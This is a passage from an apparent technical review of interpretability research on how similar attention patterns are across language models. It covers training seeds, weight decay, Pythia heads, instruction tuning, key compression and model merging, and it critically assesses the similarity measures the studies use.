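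Longer prompts lowered the scores sharply. Bali and colleagues tested prompts of 5 to 50 words and attribute the drop to more varied interactions between tokens. Part of the drop comes from the causal mask, which limits the first few tokens to attending to only a few positions, so all heads have somewhat similar patterns at the start of a text. If one head always attends to the current token and another spreads its attention evenly, the cosine between their patterns falls from 0.68 for 5 tokens to 0.30 for 50, even though neither head's rule changes.

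### What weight decay changes

Bali and colleagues trained half of the configurations with Adam without weight decay and half with AdamW, a training method that uses weight decay to keep shrinking a model's parameters towards zero. AdamW clearly raised the scores in deep models and in all models without feed-forward layers, and it left perplexity almost unchanged. They recommend AdamW as an easy way to get circuits that reappear when someone retrains a model.

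They suspect that growing weights cause the instability. Layers with larger query matrices had lower scores in all 18 configurations with at least four layers, with correlations from −0.03 to −0.96. (The two-layer models can't add evidence, because a correlation between two points is always 1 or −1.)

But smaller query and key weights also make attention flatter, and flat patterns resemble each other whatever the heads do. If two heads spread their attention evenly, their patterns have a cosine of exactly 1, even if one head copies names and the other copies punctuation. Weight decay may therefore have raised the scores without making the heads' functions more alike. Reporting the entropy of the patterns alongside their cosine would help separate these effects. In the GPT-2 small models, the learning rate also differed (0.00005 with Adam and 0.0001 with AdamW), so that comparison doesn't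 isolate weight decay.

To test whether the unstable heads matter, Bali and colleagues set the output of each head to zero and measured the rise in perplexity. In deeper layers, the less stable heads tended to be more important, but the correlations were small and noisy. They also compared the residual streams of different runs and found them more stable than the heads. However, they measured the heads with cosine similarity and the residual streams with centred kernel alignment, which tests whether two models represent the same inputs as similar to one another. A higher value on the second scale than on the first doesn't by itself show greater stability.

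This instability matters most for claims about circuits. Bali and colleagues warn that a circuit found in a model trained on data about a disease shouldn't be taken to explain the disease until it has also appeared in retrained copies of the model.

### Heads that appear on time but in different places

Researchers can also define a kind of head and look for it in each model, instead of matching heads by overall similarity. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, did this with previous-token heads, which supply the information that induction heads rely on. He measured the average weight each head gave to the preceding token in nine seeds of four Pythia models (14 to 410 million parameters) at 16 points in training.

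In nearly every model, the strongest previous-token head developed after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. Its layer varied more than its timing. In the smallest model, such heads tended to form in layer 3 for some seeds and in layer 4 for others. Comparing only heads in the same layer across seeds would miss these matches, even though the heads have the same pattern. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier, with a higher peak weight on the preceding token.

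Trott plotted the weight of the strongest head over training and correlated these curves between models. The average correlation was 0.99 between models of the same size trained from different seeds, and 0.95 between models of different sizes. The shared timing of the rise is better evidence of similarity between the models than these correlations, because any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly.

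Trott distinguishes five senses in which attention heads in two models can be the same. They may do the same job, appear at the same time in training, sit at the same depth, connect to other parts of the model in the same way, or occupy the same region of the space of possible weights. He treats doing the same job as the minimum requirement and acknowledges that his study tested only what the heads attend to, not what they contribute to predictions.

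In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) show how misleading it can be to compare attention on only one set of texts. They looked for heads that help a model work out the meaning of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In the 14-million-parameter Pythia model, one head in layer 3 gave the clarifying word an average attention weight of 0.76. But the clarifying word always came directly before the ambiguous one, so a head that simply attends to the previous token would have scored well too.

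They then changed the sentences, for example by inserting "kind of" between the two words or by moving the clue to a verb. The heads in the small model were sensitive to these changes, while several heads in the 410-million-parameter model kept attending to the clue. With only the original sentences, heads in the two models could have seemed to be the same kind. Removing the selected heads made the models worse at telling the meanings apart, especially the small one.

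### Size and instruction tuning

*Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (2023) compares LLaMA, a family of base models, with Alpaca and Vicuna, which other developers made by fine-tuning LLaMA to follow instructions. The models read about 150 sentences from science articles. The paper uses the name "JS divergence" for the average of KL divergence in the two directions, summed over the rows of each sentence's attention matrix. This measure has no maximum and tends to grow with sentence length, but the comparison with the reference is still fair because both use the same formula and sentences.

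Increasing model size from 7 to 13 billion parameters changed attention by much more than the reference in all three families. Instruction tuning changed it by less than the reference in three of four cases; Vicuna 13B was the exception. The paper concludes that size affects attention a great deal and instruction tuning only a little.

The second half of that conclusion is better supported. Alpaca and Vicuna started from LLaMA's weights, as did the two Vicuna versions used as the reference, so all of these comparisons are between closely related models. The 7B and 13B models shared no weights. Bali and colleagues found that even models of identical size can differ substantially after separate training. Some of the difference that the paper attributes to size would therefore probably appear between two 13B models trained with different seeds, and that pair would have been the right reference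 for size.

The heads of LLaMA and its fine-tuned descendants correspond one to one, so they could also have been compared individually, without first averaging the heads in each layer.

Instruction tuning had a clearer effect on attention when the text contained an instruction than when it was a plain sentence. The researchers put "Please translate this sentence into German:" or a request for a paraphrase before each sentence and measured how far attention within the sentence shifted. It shifted in all the models, particularly in the early layers. In the later layers, the shift shrank in LLaMA but grew in Alpaca and Vicuna. A prefix of five random words didn't produce this difference, so extra text alone doesn't explain it.

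The paper also used attention to predict the eye movements of people reading the same sentences. It combined all the heads in a layer by linear regression and divided the fit by the fit between readers. For native English speakers, this ratio was 35% for GPT-2 Large, 53% for LLaMA 7B and 56% for LLaMA 13B. Instruction tuning lowered the ratio by about one point or less. The larger models may score higher partly because they have more heads per layer to combine. GPT-2 Large has 20, LLaMA 7B has 32 and LLaMA 13B has 40.

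These results may not describe current models, because developers now do far more training after pretraining than Alpaca and Vicuna received. Alpaca's tuning used 52,000 examples, and Vicuna's used 70,000 conversations.

### A compressed copy of one model

Compression gives the cleanest comparison, because the compressed copy has the same heads in the same places as the original. Karmore compared attention in GPT-2 and in copies whose keys took up less memory. Two copies stored each number less precisely, in 8 or 4 bits. The others used LOOKAT, which replaces each key with 2 to 16 references.

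| Stored keys | KL divergence | Spearman's rho | Top-5 overlap | Cosine of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit numbers | 0.005 | 0.9999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4-bit numbers | 1.67 | 0.973 | 0.842 | 0.987 |
| LOOKAT, 16 references | 3.11 | 0.961 | 0.793 | 0.947 |
| LOOKAT, 8 references | 2.87 | 0.960 | 0.798 | 0.953 |
| LOOKAT, 4 references | 4.68 | 0.957 | 0.781 | 0.950 |
| LOOKAT, 2 references | 4.47 | 0.959 | 0.785 | 0.957 |

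By every measure, 8-bit storage is nearly perfect and 4-bit storage comes next. Within LOOKAT, KL is much higher with 2 references than with 8, but the rank correlation is almost the same and the outputs are slightly closer to the original. A KL of 4.47 means that the compressed copy gave the tokens that mattered in the original about 1/87 of their former weight, on a geometric average. The outputs may have stayed close because the value vectors were similar, as in the recurrent classifiers of 2019, or because cosine similarity ignores changes in vector length.

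The differences between the LOOKAT versions may also be noise. Karmore measured only the first attention layer on three texts, and the KL divergence of 4.47 has a standard deviation of 2.76. He reports no task scores, so we can't tell from this experiment which measure predicts a loss of quality.

Teng and colleagues provide some evidence on that question, although they didn't compare the attention of compressed and uncompressed models. When they removed position information from the keys of SlimKV's summary tokens, the new attention patterns had a correlation of 0.971 with the old ones, compared with 0.757 for ordinary tokens. Performance on LongBench, a set of tasks with long texts, also fell much less when they removed the information from summary tokens than from ordinary ones.

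Attention similarity and task quality therefore moved in the same direction, but two cases can't establish a general relationship. Quality also fell even with a correlation of 0.971. In a version of Llama-3.1-8B, compressing texts to 1/32 of their length lowered the LongBench score from 49.5 to 43.7, and removing position information from the summary tokens lowered it further to 41.3. The second drop was about 40% as large as the first, although removing the position information barely changed the attention patterns. To find out which measure is useful, researchers would need to record both attention similarity and task scores for many methods and levels of compression.

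### Attention similarity as a guide to merging

Developers can merge the parameters of two fine-tuned versions of a model in several ways. Linear merging averages the parameters, SLERP interpolates along an arc instead of a straight line, and TIES drops small values and resolves sign conflicts. The best method depends on the models. In *SimMerge*, Bolton, Aakanksha and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to choose a method without testing every merge.

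The network's inputs include the cosine similarity between the attention patterns of corresponding heads, summarised over heads, layers and prompts. Heads can be matched by number because all the models descend from the same base model. Other inputs compare the models' parameters, hidden states and next-token probabilities.

Bolton and colleagues trained the network on 240 merges of models with 7 billion parameters. They measured how much each merge closed the gap between a non-specialist model and a specialist. Merges of two models closed 65.0% of the gap on average with the network's choices, compared with 41.8% for the best single method. The network also worked on models with 111 billion parameters without retraining.

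The more alike the models' attention patterns were, the more often TIES performed best and the less often linear merging did. But parameter similarity had the same relationship with the results, so the attention data may have added little. Bolton and colleagues didn't test the network without the attention inputs. For merges of three or more models, they estimated the attention similarity of intermediate models by averaging the similarities of their parents, which is only a rough guide to a merged model's actual attention patterns.

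### Equal attention and equal behaviour

Two models can have identical attention patterns and give opposite answers. In the "dull slow film" example, the verdict is the first entry of the head's output minus the second. With the original value vectors, the verdict is 0.42. In another model with the same attention weights but a value vector of (−1, 0) for "dull", it is −0.91.

Whether two models with the same attention weights also behave the same depends on what else they share. LOOKAT changes only the keys, so if every head's attention weights stayed exactly the same, so would the network's output. Fine-tuning can change all the parameters, so matching attention is much weaker evidence of matching behaviour. Alpaca follows instructions far better than LLaMA, yet their average attention differed by less than that of two nearly identical versions of Vicuna. For models trained separately, equal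 attention shows only that their heads attend to the same positions on the texts tested, and those positions may hold different information.

Different attention doesn't imply different behaviour either. Bali and colleagues' models reached similar perplexity with quite different heads in their middle layers. But similar perplexity is only weak evidence that models behave alike, because two models can have the same average error and fail on different texts.

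Comparing two models' outputs is a more direct way to tell whether they behave alike than comparing their attention, and it usually takes less compute. Comparing attention is useful for finding where a difference in behaviour comes from, and an intervention can test whether attention is the cause. Baherwani and colleagues transplanted attention patterns between two checkpoints of one training run, and the same test should work between a base model and its fine-tuned version. If giving one model the other's patterns doesn't bring their outputs closer together, the difference in attention didn't cause the difference in behaviour on that text.
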